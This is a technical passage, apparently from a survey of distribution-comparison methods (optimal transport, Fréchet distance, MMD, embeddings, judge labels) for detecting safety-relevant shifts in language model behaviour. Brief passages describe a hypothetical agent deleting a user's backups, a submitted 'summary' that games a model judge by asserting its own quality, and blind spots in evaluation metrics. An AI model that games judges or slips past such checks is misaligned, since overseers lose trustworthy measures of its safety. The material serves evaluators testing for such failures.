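Total variation and KL divergence depend only on the probabilities, so swapping the names "refusal" and "harmful" in the dose example would leave both unchanged. *Optimal transport* also uses a cost for turning one kind of answer into another. With a suitable cost, it assigns a larger distance to the rise in dangerous doses than to the rise in refusals. Kernel distances instead use a measure of similarity between answers, and the pass/fail test is a special case.

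### Moving probability at a cost

A *transport plan* is a table of moves that turns the old distribution $P$ into the new one $Q$. Its entry $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of probability that moves from outcome $i$ to outcome $j$. Row $i$ adds up to $P_i$ and column $j$ to $Q_j$, so the plan uses up all of $P$ and produces exactly $Q$. If moving one unit of probability from $i$ to $j$ costs $c_{ij}$, the *Wasserstein distance* is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

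$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, c_{ij}.$$

If the distance is 0 between identical outputs and 1 between any two different outputs, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation, which was 0.30 for Q1 and 0.01 for Q2.

Suppose instead that moves among full answers, partial answers and refusals still cost 1, but moves into or out of the harmful category cost 100. Turning P into Q1 means moving 0.30 from full answers to refusals, which costs 0.30 × 1 = 0.30. Turning P into Q2 means moving 0.01 from partial answers to harmful ones, which costs 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Q2 is now more than three times as far from P as Q1 is.

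| Cost of a move into the harmful category | Distance from P to Q1 | Distance from P to Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 10.00 |

The ranking flips at a cost of 30, the same threshold as in the earlier calculation of expected loss. A shift from full answers to partial ones, both harmless, increases the Wasserstein distance but not the expected loss, because that calculation gave both kinds of answer a cost of zero.

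The harm-weighted distance $W$ also puts an upper limit on any increase in the share of harmful answers. Each unit of probability moved from harmless to harmful answers adds 100 to the distance, so the share cannot have risen by more than $W/100$. A true distance of 0.05 would rule out a rise of more than one answer in 2,000, though a distance estimated from samples has sampling error.

A large distance is harder to interpret, because moving probability between two answers adds the same amount in either direction. A new model that replaced all of P's dangerous doses with correct ones would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 away from P, and so would a model that gave twice as many dangerous doses and correspondingly fewer correct ones. One solution is to count moves out of the harmful category as 0. The improved model then scores 0 and the worse one still scores 0.1. The result is no longer strictly a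 distance, since two different distributions can score 0, but it shows whether the model became more dangerous.

If the reference gives a single answer a probability of 1, only one transport plan is possible, and the distance is the average transport cost from the model's answers to that one. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) measures a text's persuasive effect as the drop in distance between a model's answers and a chosen target when the text is added to the prompt. An auditor could use the same method to measure how far a planted document pulls a model's answers towards a dangerous one.

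### Transport on behaviour scores

When a judge gives each answer a number, a natural cost is the difference between the numbers. The cheapest plan then matches the lowest old score with the lowest new score, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. For $n$ scores from each model, sorted in ascending order as $a_{(1)}, \dots, a_{(n)}$ and $b_{(1)}, \dots, b_{(n)}$, the distance is

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| a_{(i)} - b_{(i)} \right|.$$

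Suppose an old model's five answers have harm scores of 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a new model's have 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Both averages are 0.2. The new model's third score is 0.25 lower and its fifth is 0.25 higher, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5/5 = 0.1. If a score of 0.75 or more counts as a failure, only the new model has one.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that the Wasserstein distance is the sum of two one-sided parts. Here the increases contribute 0.05 and the decreases another 0.05. The change in the average score is zero because it equals the increases minus the decreases. If every score moves in the same direction, the distance equals the size of the change in the average and adds no information.

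Something similar may have happened when Richter, He and colleagues (2024) compared variants of Llama 3 8B in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, using toxicity scores between 0 and 1. The average score and the Wasserstein distance from the original model rose together. The most toxic and most distant variant was one fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, rather than the one trained to refuse less. Richter and colleagues add that a Wasserstein estimate gives no rule for deciding whether a model has really changed, so an auditor also needs a statistical test.

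The same calculation can measure bias. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) fills a template with different genders or nationalities, scores the sentiment of the model's answers, and computes the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores. Survey researchers also use Wasserstein distance because KL divergence, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, treats a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" the same as a shift to "strongly disagree".

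Chittepu and colleagues used optimal transport to train a model. The existing method Safe RLHF trains a model to be helpful while keeping the average harm score of its answers below a limit. They replaced the limit with a requirement on the whole distribution of harm scores. The reductions in score from the starting model, summed over all ranks, must reach a set amount. In principle, scores at some ranks could still rise, but they report that such rises typically shrink towards zero during training. The ranks can be weighted, so a medical service could put most of the weight on the most harmful answers, while a general assistant could spread it evenly.

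In the paper's experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the cost model classified 55% of answers as safe before Safe RLHF and 93% after it. The new method reached between 88% and 97%, depending on the weighting, with the best result coming from counting only the worst part of the distribution. The model trained that way had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF model but a lower cost on its worst answers, so a test based on averages would reject it.

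The evidence for greater safety is weaker with a different judge. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training, this model's answers won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF's, lost 24.9% and tied the rest when OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

### Who should set the cost

Setting the cost at 100 means counting one extra dangerous dose as equal in harm to 100 extra refusals. That number is a judgement about harm, so sampling cannot supply it. A developer who wanted to release Q2 could look at the results, choose a cost of 20, and report that Q2 was the smaller change. The cost should therefore be fixed before anyone runs the comparison, preferably by people who know the consequences of the answers, such as pharmacists and poison specialists in this case. Publishing the break-even value of 30 alongside the result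 would let readers who weigh the harms differently draw their own conclusions.

Ratings are one source of numbers. *ManagerBench* (2025), a test of whether models put their goals ahead of avoiding harm, had people rate how severe the harm in its scenarios seemed. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a model to grade answers as negligible, low, moderate or high in harm, based on the severity and likelihood of the worst outcome. An answer that could lead to moderate harm counts as low if the harm is unlikely and as high if it is very likely. Such a scale orders the levels but doesn't set the distances between them, so someone still has to decide how many low-harm answers are as bad as one high-harm answer. Coding the levels as 0, 1, 2 and 3 is probably a poor choice, since it makes one high-harm answer only as bad as three low-harm ones.

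Costs can also come from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes the cost model used in Safe RLHF because it has to give one answer a higher cost even when both are harmless. Ten answers to a prompt produce 45 such comparisons but only 10 labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons dominate the training. The paper gives cases where the learned cost differs sharply from expert judgement. Chittepu and colleagues calculated their safety percentages with a cost model trained by the same procedure as Safe RLHF's, which is another reason to give the HarmBench result more weight.

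For free text, researchers often use the distance between embeddings as the transport cost, as the SOL score in the previous section does. This avoids assigning a number to each kind of harm, but it is still a judgement, because an answer counts as more serious the further its embedding is from those of the old answers, whether or not it is harmful.

### The Fréchet distance and its blind spot

Exact transport between two large sets of embeddings is slow to compute, and the estimate can need a great many samples. The *Fréchet distance* is a popular shortcut. It treats each set as if it followed a normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), for which the Wasserstein distance with squared differences as the cost has a simple formula:

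$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left( \Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_Q \Sigma_P)^{1/2} \right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one coordinate, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

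The Fréchet distance is named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who studied distances between probability distributions in a 1957 paper (Wu, 2026, *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*). The formula later became the standard score for image generators, and *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) adapted it to text embeddings.

Two sets of embeddings with equal means and equal covariances have a Fréchet distance of zero, however different they are otherwise. Suppose the embeddings of an old and a new model's answers differ in only one coordinate, which is unrelated to the others. Half of the old model's answers are chatty and lie at +1, and the other half are terse and lie at −1. Of the new model's answers, 99% are in a style halfway between and lie at 0, one in 200 gives a dangerous dose and lies at +10, and one in 200 is off the subject and lies at −10. Both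 means are 0. Both variances are 1, because every old answer is 1 away from the mean, and 1% of the new answers are 10 away (0.01 × 10² = 1). The Fréchet distance is therefore zero, although only the new model gives dangerous doses.

Sorting the values gives a Wasserstein distance of 1.08, so exact transport detects a difference. But 0.99 of that comes from the change of style and only 0.045 from the dangerous doses, so the embedding distance is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is.

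An exact match like this is unlikely to arise by accident, but someone can engineer one. In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how to match the mean and covariance of any set of embeddings with a new set that contains at most two distinct points per dimension. They exploited this weakness to lower the Fréchet score of generated images without visibly changing them.

Distributions of behaviour scores can also differ when their means and variances match. Richter and colleagues compare a normal distribution with a Poisson distribution (which takes only the values 0, 1, 2 and so on), both with mean and variance 1. If scores below 0 are unsafe, about 16% of the normal distribution is unsafe and none of the Poisson distribution is. The paper gives 18% for the normal distribution, which is slightly too high.

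On real text, the Fréchet distance can stay nearly constant while other measures vary. *SynthTextEval* compared three sets of documents with a training set of European court cases. The Fréchet distance was 0.788 for real cases held back from training, 0.797 for synthetic ones, and 0.790 for synthetic ones produced with a privacy guarantee. The MAUVE scores were 0.941, 0.485 and 0.831, respectively. The synthetic documents did differ from the real ones, since they were on average less than half as long, but the MAUVE scores may mostly reflect that difference in length.

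### Sliced and entropic transport

Two other approximations keep more of the distribution than its mean and covariance. The *sliced Wasserstein distance* turns the problem into many one-dimensional ones. It projects all the embeddings onto a line in a random direction, sorts the two sets of projections, averages the squared differences, and repeats this for other directions. If two distributions differ, their projections onto some lines will differ too, so the exact sliced distance is zero only when the distributions are equal.

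Berthet and colleagues tested a sliced distance on image embeddings, using 100 to 1,000 directions. With 5,000 images, it could replace a Fréchet score computed from 50,000. In a test that resembles the search for a small harmful cluster, they replaced between 1% and 10% of a set of general photographs with pictures of celebrities' faces and checked whether each measure ordered the mixtures correctly. With at least 5,000 images, the sliced distance did as well as MMD, and the Fréchet distance did worse.

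A harmful answer may be harder to detect than a face among photographs of animals and objects. If harmful answers differ from safe ones in a single direction, most random slices will show little of the difference, because in an embedding with 1,000 coordinates a random direction captures on average only a thousandth of the shift's squared length.

*Entropic* transport keeps all the dimensions but relaxes the search for the cheapest plan. It minimizes

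$$\sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, c_{ij} - \chi H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij} \log \pi_{ij},$$

where the entropy $H$ is higher for plans that spread probability over many moves, and $\chi$ controls how much this counts. A fast procedure, Sinkhorn's algorithm, finds the solution by rescaling the rows and columns of a table in turn until they add up correctly. The solution also changes smoothly with the data, which is why Chittepu and colleagues could use it in training. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, used an entropic method to compare language models on several scores at once, taking account of how the scores depend on each other.

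Too much smoothing makes the transport cost misleading. As $\chi$ grows, the costs have less and less effect on the plan, which ends up spreading each outcome over all the others. In the dose example with a cost of 100, moving P to itself under such a plan would have a transport cost of 0.74, more than the true distance of 0.30 between P and Q1. The *Sinkhorn divergence* corrects for this by subtracting the cost of moving each distribution to itself.

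### Maximum mean discrepancy

A *kernel* is a function $k(y, y')$ that measures how similar two answers are. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, or *MMD*, compares the similarity of answers from the same model with the similarity of answers from different models:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent answers from $Q$. To estimate it, a tester replaces each average with the average over pairs of sampled answers, leaving out the pairing of an answer with itself.

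Behind every kernel is a list of features, $\phi(y)$, such that $k(y, y') = \phi(y) \cdot \phi(y')$. MMD is the distance between the two models' average features:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \lVert \mathbb{E}[\phi(y)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(z)] \rVert.$$

The kernel therefore determines which differences MMD measures. If the features are the embedding itself, MMD is the distance between the two average embeddings, and it misses even more than the Fréchet distance does. The *Gaussian kernel*, $e^{-\lVert e(y) - e(y') \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$, has infinitely many features. It is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is very small, the kernel is close to 0 for any two different embeddings, while if $\sigma$ is very large, it is close to 1 for every pair and MMD measures little except the difference in means.

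With a width of 1, the Gaussian kernel gives a squared MMD of 0.347 in the case that the Fréchet distance missed. But if the dangerous doses were replaced by ordinary answers at 0, the value would *rise* to 0.351. The kernel responds to the change of style, and the dangerous doses slightly reduce the effect of that change by taking a few answers out of the main group. Moving the dangerous doses from +10 to +100 would not change the value, because their similarity to the other answers is already practically zero. The same move would make their contribution to the transport distance more than ten times as large.

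Several recent measures use Gaussian kernels. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) checks an answer for hallucinations, or invented content, by computing the MMD between it and answers the model gives at other temperatures. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for a type of diffusion language model, compares generated and real texts using the states of GPT-2 Large, both across all tokens and at the last one. It sets the scale of these features from distances between real texts and uses the same scale for every model it compares. Otherwise, a difference between two scores could come from the kernel rather than the models.

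MMD is also well suited to statistical testing. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) explains that MMD estimates have a known distribution in large samples, so a tester can calculate how likely a given value would be if the models were the same. A Fréchet score does not directly provide this probability.

### Pass/fail as the coarsest kernel

Suppose the only feature is the judge's label, with $\phi(y) = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a pass. The average feature is then the failure rate, $r_P$ for one model and $r_Q$ for the other, and

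$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = (r_P - r_Q)^2.$$

Comparing two failure rates therefore means comparing distributions with the coarsest kernel that can show a difference, one that sorts outputs into just two groups. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out that with such a kernel the MMD can be zero even when the distributions differ. In the dose example, the squared MMD from P is 0 for Q1 and 0.01² = 0.0001 for Q2.

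A finer kernel equals 1 when two answers belong to the same category and 0 otherwise. MMD then becomes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \sum_i (P_i - Q_i)^2.$$

With the four outcome types, the squared MMD is 0.18 for Q1 and 0.0002 for Q2. The refusals now affect the score, but the dangerous doses again barely do. A tester can build a judgement about harm into the kernel, as with a transport cost, by giving a larger value to pairs of harmful answers. If two harmful answers have a similarity of 10,000 instead of 1, Q2 scores about 1.0 and Q1 still scores 0.18.

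A pass/fail kernel is the coarsest kind, but it can be more useful than a kernel with thousands of features because it divides answers at the point where harm begins, while the finer kernel may put safe and dangerous doses close together.

The kernel can also take the prompt into account. Gao and colleagues set the similarity of two answers to zero unless both respond to the same prompt, so opposite changes on different prompts don't cancel out.

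*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) shows that a kernel can work better when it ignores most of an answer. The paper tests whether a provider is serving the model it advertised. Its kernel equals 1 only when two answers respond to the same task and choose the same tool, such as one of several equivalent calendar programs. With 20 tasks and 50 answers per task, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When an honest provider added its own instructions to the prompt, the test wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for an earlier test whose kernel compares the text. An auditor looking for harmful behaviour might want a test that responds to added instructions, since they can make a model more dangerous without affecting which calendar program it picks.

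### Kernels that separate everything

A *universal* kernel gives an MMD of zero only when two distributions are identical. One such kernel equals 1 if two answers match word for word and 0 otherwise. Another counts every string of tokens that two answers share, which takes a lot of compute. With a Gaussian kernel on embeddings, an MMD of zero guarantees only that the distributions of embeddings are identical.

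The guarantee holds for unlimited samples, but with small samples a universal kernel may have little *power* (the probability of detecting a difference that exists). With the exact-match kernel, the estimate depends entirely on repeated answers. If 100 long answers from each model contain no duplicates, every pair has a similarity of zero and the estimated MMD is zero, even if one model writes recipes and the other writes threats. Gao and colleagues found that a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token detected altered models with far fewer samples, although it lacks the guarantee.

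## How the choice of embedding changes the result

Most comparisons of free text turn each answer into an embedding and compare only the embeddings. If two different texts have the same embedding, MAUVE, the Wasserstein distance and MMD all treat them as the same text, so a finding of "no difference" covers only differences that the embedding preserves. For example, GloVe, an older method, gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and when Pillutla and colleagues used it in 2023, they averaged the lists of all the words in a text. "Take two tablets every eight hours" and "Take eight tablets every two hours" contain the same six words and so have the same average, although one means 6 tablets a day and the other 96. With this embedding, none of the three measures would detect that a model had switched from one instruction to the other, however many answers were sampled.

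Newer embeddings do depend on word order, but they lose other information, and it is hard to guess in advance what they lose.

### Planted errors

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested metrics by deliberately damaging good text and checking whether the score fell. For MAUVE, they took 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each. Half served as the reference, and the other half stood in for the output of a perfect model. In each paragraph of the second half, they replaced ten consecutive tokens with either random tokens or the same tokens in shuffled order. They computed the score with GPT-2, the default embedding, and with RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which use the text on both sides of each token.

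| Change to every text | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

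When MAUVE used GPT-2 for its embedding, putting gibberish at the start of all 1,000 texts lowered the score by only 0.012, less than the standard deviation of 0.016 across repeated runs. Putting the same gibberish at the end lowered the score almost to zero. MAUVE takes the embedding from GPT-2's internal state at the last token, and He and colleagues found that this state depends mostly on nearby tokens. The start of a text can therefore have almost no effect on the embedding, even when the model has processed every word.

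Changing the embedding fixed this fault but not all the others. When He and colleagues swapped pairs of sentences within a paragraph, leaving the last sentence in place, the score did not fall steadily with GPT-2 or RoBERTa, even though the paragraphs no longer made sense. They therefore suggest pairing RoBERTa with a perplexity measure. ELECTRA passed this test and also agreed best with the human ratings from the original MAUVE study, with a correlation of 0.976 on "human-like" against 0.952 for GPT-2. But it reacts very strongly to missing articles and prepositions, so in a safety comparison a harmless change in grammar could outweigh a change in content.

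These experiments put an error in every text, whereas a safety failure might affect one answer in a hundred. At that rate, MAUVE barely changes even when the bad answers are perfectly separated, as Q2's score of 0.999 showed. ELECTRA's low scores therefore show that the errors change its embeddings, but not that MAUVE would catch such errors at realistic rates.

### Text beyond the length limit

Many embedding models discard everything after a fixed number of tokens. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) generate synthetic scientific abstracts and clinical notes that protect the privacy of the originals. They list the default limits of five embedding models that earlier researchers had used with MAUVE: 75 tokens for one, 128 for another and 256 for the other three. The real clinical notes average about 450 tokens, so a 256-token limit cuts off the last 43% of a note of average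 length.

Hu and colleagues also scored one synthetic dataset with several embedding models. Two older, weaker models gave it higher MAUVE scores than the stronger Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and they conclude that weak embeddings inflate the score. Part of the inflation may come from input limits, since the two weaker models read at most 75 and 256 tokens. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of input length in *Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility*. They let the same embedding model read more tokens of the same texts, which substantially lowered every system's score. This is expected in theory, because truncating texts, like clustering them, can never increase a KL divergence.

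An embedding model that reads only the start of a transcript can miss every difference between two *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. Suppose a task's transcript runs to 4,000 tokens, and in 20% of runs an updated model deletes the user's backups at about token 3,000. The old model never does this, but the two behave identically up to that point. An embedding model with a limit of 256 tokens processes only the first 6.4% of the transcript, much of it probably the task instructions, so the two distributions of embeddings are equal. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag the update 5% of the time, however many transcripts the tester collected. Embedding the last 256 tokens instead would also miss the deletion, because they begin at token 3,745.

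A tester could cut the transcript into 16 windows, with the deletion in the twelfth. But if the tester averaged the 16 embeddings, the deletion would move the average only a sixteenth as far as it moves the twelfth window's embedding. Treating each window as a separate text also dilutes the change. The deletion occurs in a fifth of runs, so if the rest of the transcript stays the same, it affects only one window in 80. The total variation between the two sets of windows is then at most 0.0125, compared with 0.20 for whole transcripts.

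An embedding model with a longer input limit would process the whole transcript, but its embedding might not reflect the deletion. In He and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2's embeddings barely reflected errors about 130 tokens before the end of the text, and here the deletion is 1,000 tokens before the end. Newer models may well do better. A more direct approach is to extract and compare the commands the agent ran.

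### Stable rankings and unstable scores

The original MAUVE paper seems to contradict much of this. In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with RoBERTa, found a rank correlation of 0.993 between the two sets of scores, and concluded that MAUVE is robust to the choice of embedding. In their 2023 paper, the correlation was 0.962 for the same pair of embeddings on web text and 0.971 between GPT-2 and Grover on news. *SynthTextEval* also describes MAUVE as robust to the choice of embedding, though for relative comparisons.

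A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so rankings can stay the same across embeddings even when the scores change. Suppose one embedding gives three models scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, and another gives them 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but a rule that approves any model scoring at least 0.90 would approve one model with the first embedding and all three with the second. A safety tester who compares an update with its predecessor has a single score and no ranking, so evidence that rankings are stable is of little use to them.

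The MAUVE score also depends on settings that have nothing to do with the text, such as the scaling constant $c$. *EPSVec* (2026), which presents a method for generating private synthetic text, shows that the method's output would get a near-perfect score with $c = 0.9$, a value that earlier researchers had used, and a much lower score at higher values of $c$. With a KL divergence of 0.1, a coordinate on the divergence curve is 0.91 at $c = 0.9$ and 0.61 at the recommended value of 5.

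The high correlations also reflect which models Pillutla and colleagues ranked. Their settings ranged from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling from the largest GPT-2, and almost any embedding can distinguish those. GloVe's scores had a correlation of 0.993 with the default's, yet shuffling all the words in a text leaves its GloVe embedding unchanged. An embedding can therefore agree almost perfectly with the default on these models and still not distinguish "two tablets every eight hours" from "eight tablets every two hours". With the more varied generators that Franca and Tong tested, changing the embedding altered even the ranking.

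### Refusals, harmful answers and changes of style

A safety tester needs to know whether a general-purpose embedding separates a refusal from a harmful answer to the same request. None of these studies tested that, so the evidence is indirect. The embedding probably does separate them in most cases, but mainly because refusals are short and use stock phrases. A harmful answer and a safe answer on the same topic are harder to separate, since they may have the same length, layout and vocabulary and differ only in a number or a missing warning.

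He et al. negated a growing share of the sentences in their texts, turning "She went" into "She did not go", and they do not list MAUVE among the metrics that failed. MAUVE might therefore detect an update that makes a model tell patients two drugs are safe together when the previous version said they were not. But to pass the test, a metric's score only had to keep falling as more sentences were negated, so a rare reversal could still change the score too little to notice.

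Whether an embedding separates two similar answers depends on how it was trained. Diffusion language models generate better text when words that could fill the same gap have embeddings that lie close together. The embeddings of Google's T5Gemma-2 keep such words apart, so Zhang and colleagues trained a second embedding model to bring them closer. The generated text improved, but accuracy on a standard test of classifying sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable fell from 89.4% to 78.1%. "Good" and "bad" can fill the same gap in a review, just as "5 mg" and "50 mg" can in a prescription. These are embeddings of individual tokens, so the drop may be a different size for whole answers.

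Style and length also make large distances hard to interpret. In *GEMCo*, the paper on substitute counselling data, length had a large effect on MAUVE. Even after the researchers matched messages for length, the role-played part of the substitute data scored just 0.196 against the real messages. Length therefore does not explain the whole difference, but the score does not show what else differed. After a model update, a low score could reflect a change in the tone of the answers or in their safety.

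### Labels instead of embeddings

A judge can identify harm directly by sorting each answer into full, partial, refusal or harmful. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose then counts as harmful however long or polite it is, and the tester can use any divergence to compare the label frequencies. But this comparison covers only the behaviours that someone named in advance.

Comparing only selected fields can miss other differences between texts, as Hu and colleagues found. They had a language model fill in eight fields for each scientific abstract, such as the organism and the sample size, and compared how often each value appeared in real and synthetic text. They then trained a generator with a reward for matching the requested fields. One output was a single short sentence that matched all eight and received the top score, although it was nothing like an abstract. An embedding comparison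 would probably have detected a general shift to one-sentence abstracts.

*GEMCo* used both approaches on the same data and got different results. Classifiers sorted what the counsellors were doing into nine categories, such as analysing a problem or offering help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the substitute and the real conversations was 0.0035, against 0.0016 between random halves of the real data. Two English counselling datasets were 0.27 and 0.31 away. By this measure, the substitute is very close to the real conversations. But its MAUVE score was 0.560, well below the 0.940 for two halves of the real data.

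Both results can be right because real clients write much longer messages than the substitute's clients, and the labels don't record length. The labels can reasonably be used to study counselling strategies, but not to train a model to write like a real client.

The judge also makes mistakes. When Hu and colleagues ran the same Gemini model twice on the same abstracts, the two runs agreed on 84% of the fields, while Gemini and Qwen agreed on 69%. The fields had about 13 options each and some were ambiguous, so a judge that only separates harmful from harmless answers may be more consistent.

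Even a fairly accurate judge can hide a change in rare harm. If a share $r$ of answers is harmful, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, it reports a harmful share of

$$rs + (1 - r)f.$$

The reported difference between two models is then $(r_Q - r_P)(s - f)$. In the drug-dose example, a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would report 2.1% harmful answers for the old model P and 3.0% for Q2, so an elevenfold rise would look like a rise of about 40%. The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models. If the new model's style led the judge to flag 4% of harmless answers instead of 2%, the reported share of harmful answers would rise by about two percentage points, twice the true increase from P to Q2, even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

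The text being scored can also manipulate the judge. He et al. tested UniEval, which scores summaries by asking a small language model questions about them. They submitted a "summary" that contained only the claim that it was coherent, consistent and relevant. It scored 0.905 overall, higher than the 0.864 for human-written summaries. UniEval is far weaker than a modern judge, but the weakness is still worth testing for, particularly when the model under test might detect that a judge will read its answers.

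Labels work better than embeddings for harms that someone can name, provided a good judge assigns them. Embeddings are still useful for finding changes nobody thought to label, as long as the tester knows what they can detect.

### Checks an evaluator can run

The easiest check is to count tokens and report what share of the answers fits within the embedding model's limit. The tester can then repeat the comparison with several embeddings, preferably from models of different designs. *How to DP-fy Your Data* advises choosing an embedding that captures what matters for the intended use. Hu and colleagues did this by using one model trained on scientific abstracts and another trained on medical articles. Agreement between embeddings is only weak reassurance, since they may share a fault. Disagreement is more useful, because the tester can then read the answers that only one embedding separates.

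A tester can measure the score's sensitivity directly by planting harmful answers. The tester could split 2,000 answers from the old model at random into two sets of 1,000, compute the score, and repeat with new splits to find the range of scores to expect when nothing has changed. The tester then replaces 10, 50 or 200 answers in one set with harmful versions and looks for the smallest number that pushes the score out of that range. If replacing 50 answers leaves the score within the range, the comparison can't rule out a harmful rate of 5%.

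The planted answers should differ from the originals as little as possible, for instance only in the dose. If they also differ in length or tone, the comparison may detect the change in style and miss the harm. The results of He et al. are a good reason to plant the change at the start, middle and end of different answers. This check covers only the kind of harm that the tester planted, just as a list of labels covers only the harms on it. The comparison itself may still respond to other kinds of change.

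Output length needs to be controlled separately. *RankGen* (2022), which introduces a model for ranking possible continuations of a text, kept all outputs between 70 and 80 words because MAUVE gives shorter texts higher scores. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) scored all its main systems on a common 512-token window and found that part of the gap between its own model and a rival had come from how length was handled.

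Cutting answers to a common length throws away their endings, where the harm may be. Selecting answers of similar length keeps the endings but can drop the harmful answers if they tend to be longer. A tester can avoid both problems by having a model rewrite the old answers in the length and style of the new ones, checking that the content has not changed, and comparing the rewritten answers with the originals. If this rewriting moves the score as far as the update did, the score is not evidence that the update changed anything beyond length and style.

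## How many samples a comparison needs

Even if an embedding separates safe doses from dangerous ones perfectly, a comparison still has sampling error. Two sets of 5,000 answers from the same model will almost never fall into the clusters in exactly the same proportions, so the divergence between them will be above zero even though the model hasn't changed. The size of that divergence depends on the measure, the number of answers, and how the tester spreads the answers over prompts.

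### Why a model appears to differ from itself

Chance differences do not cancel out in an estimated KL divergence, because it grows with their squares. Suppose cluster $i$ has the same true probability $p_i$ in both samples, and samples of $n$ answers give it the frequencies $\hat p_i$ and $\hat q_i$. When the differences are small,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, \hat q) \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(\hat p_i - \hat q_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

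Each frequency has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/n$, so the squared difference averages $2p_i(1-p_i)/n$. Putting that into the sum gives an expected value of about

$$\frac{k-1}{n} \text{ nats}$$

for $k$ clusters. Statisticians call this the *plug-in bias*, because it comes from plugging estimated frequencies into the formula as if they were the true ones.

With MAUVE's usual 500 clusters and 5,000 answers from each model, the bias is 499/5,000, or about 0.1 nats. That is about six times the true difference of 0.017 nats between Q2, the model with more dangerous doses, and the old model. Reducing the bias to 0.017 nats would take about 29,000 answers from each model. Using the four outcome types instead of 500 clusters reduces the bias to 0.0006 nats with 5,000 answers from each model.

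Other divergences have the same problem. The bias of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a quarter as large, 0.025 nats, but its true value for Q2 is only 0.0025. By the same approximation, two samples from one model would get a MAUVE score of about 0.97, well below the 0.999 that Q2 gets without sampling error.

The bias is large but predictable. At these settings, repeated comparisons of a model with itself would typically vary by only about 0.006 nats around their average of 0.1. If the clusters kept the dangerous doses separate, the result for Q2 would be about 0.117 nats. A tester would learn nothing from that number alone, but would have a fair chance of noticing the difference after also comparing the old model with itself.

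### Too many clusters or too few

Using fewer clusters reduces the bias but puts more unlike answers together, and merging answers can only shrink the true divergence, as Pimentel and colleagues proved. Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021), in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, worked out how the two errors trade off. They studied a relative of MAUVE, the *frontier integral*, which averages the KL divergences from the mixtures over all mixing weights and lies between 0 and 1. Its expected error is at most

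$$C\left[\frac{1}{k} + \log n \left(\frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right)\right],$$

where $C$ is a constant that they do not specify. The part with $n$ in it is the sampling error, which grows with the number of clusters, and $1/k$ is the error from clustering. The two balance when $k$ grows in proportion to the cube root of $n$, so a tester with eight times as many answers should only double the number of clusters. In simulations with two-dimensional data, this rule clearly beat the other powers of $n$ that Liu and colleagues tried once there were 10,000 samples or more.

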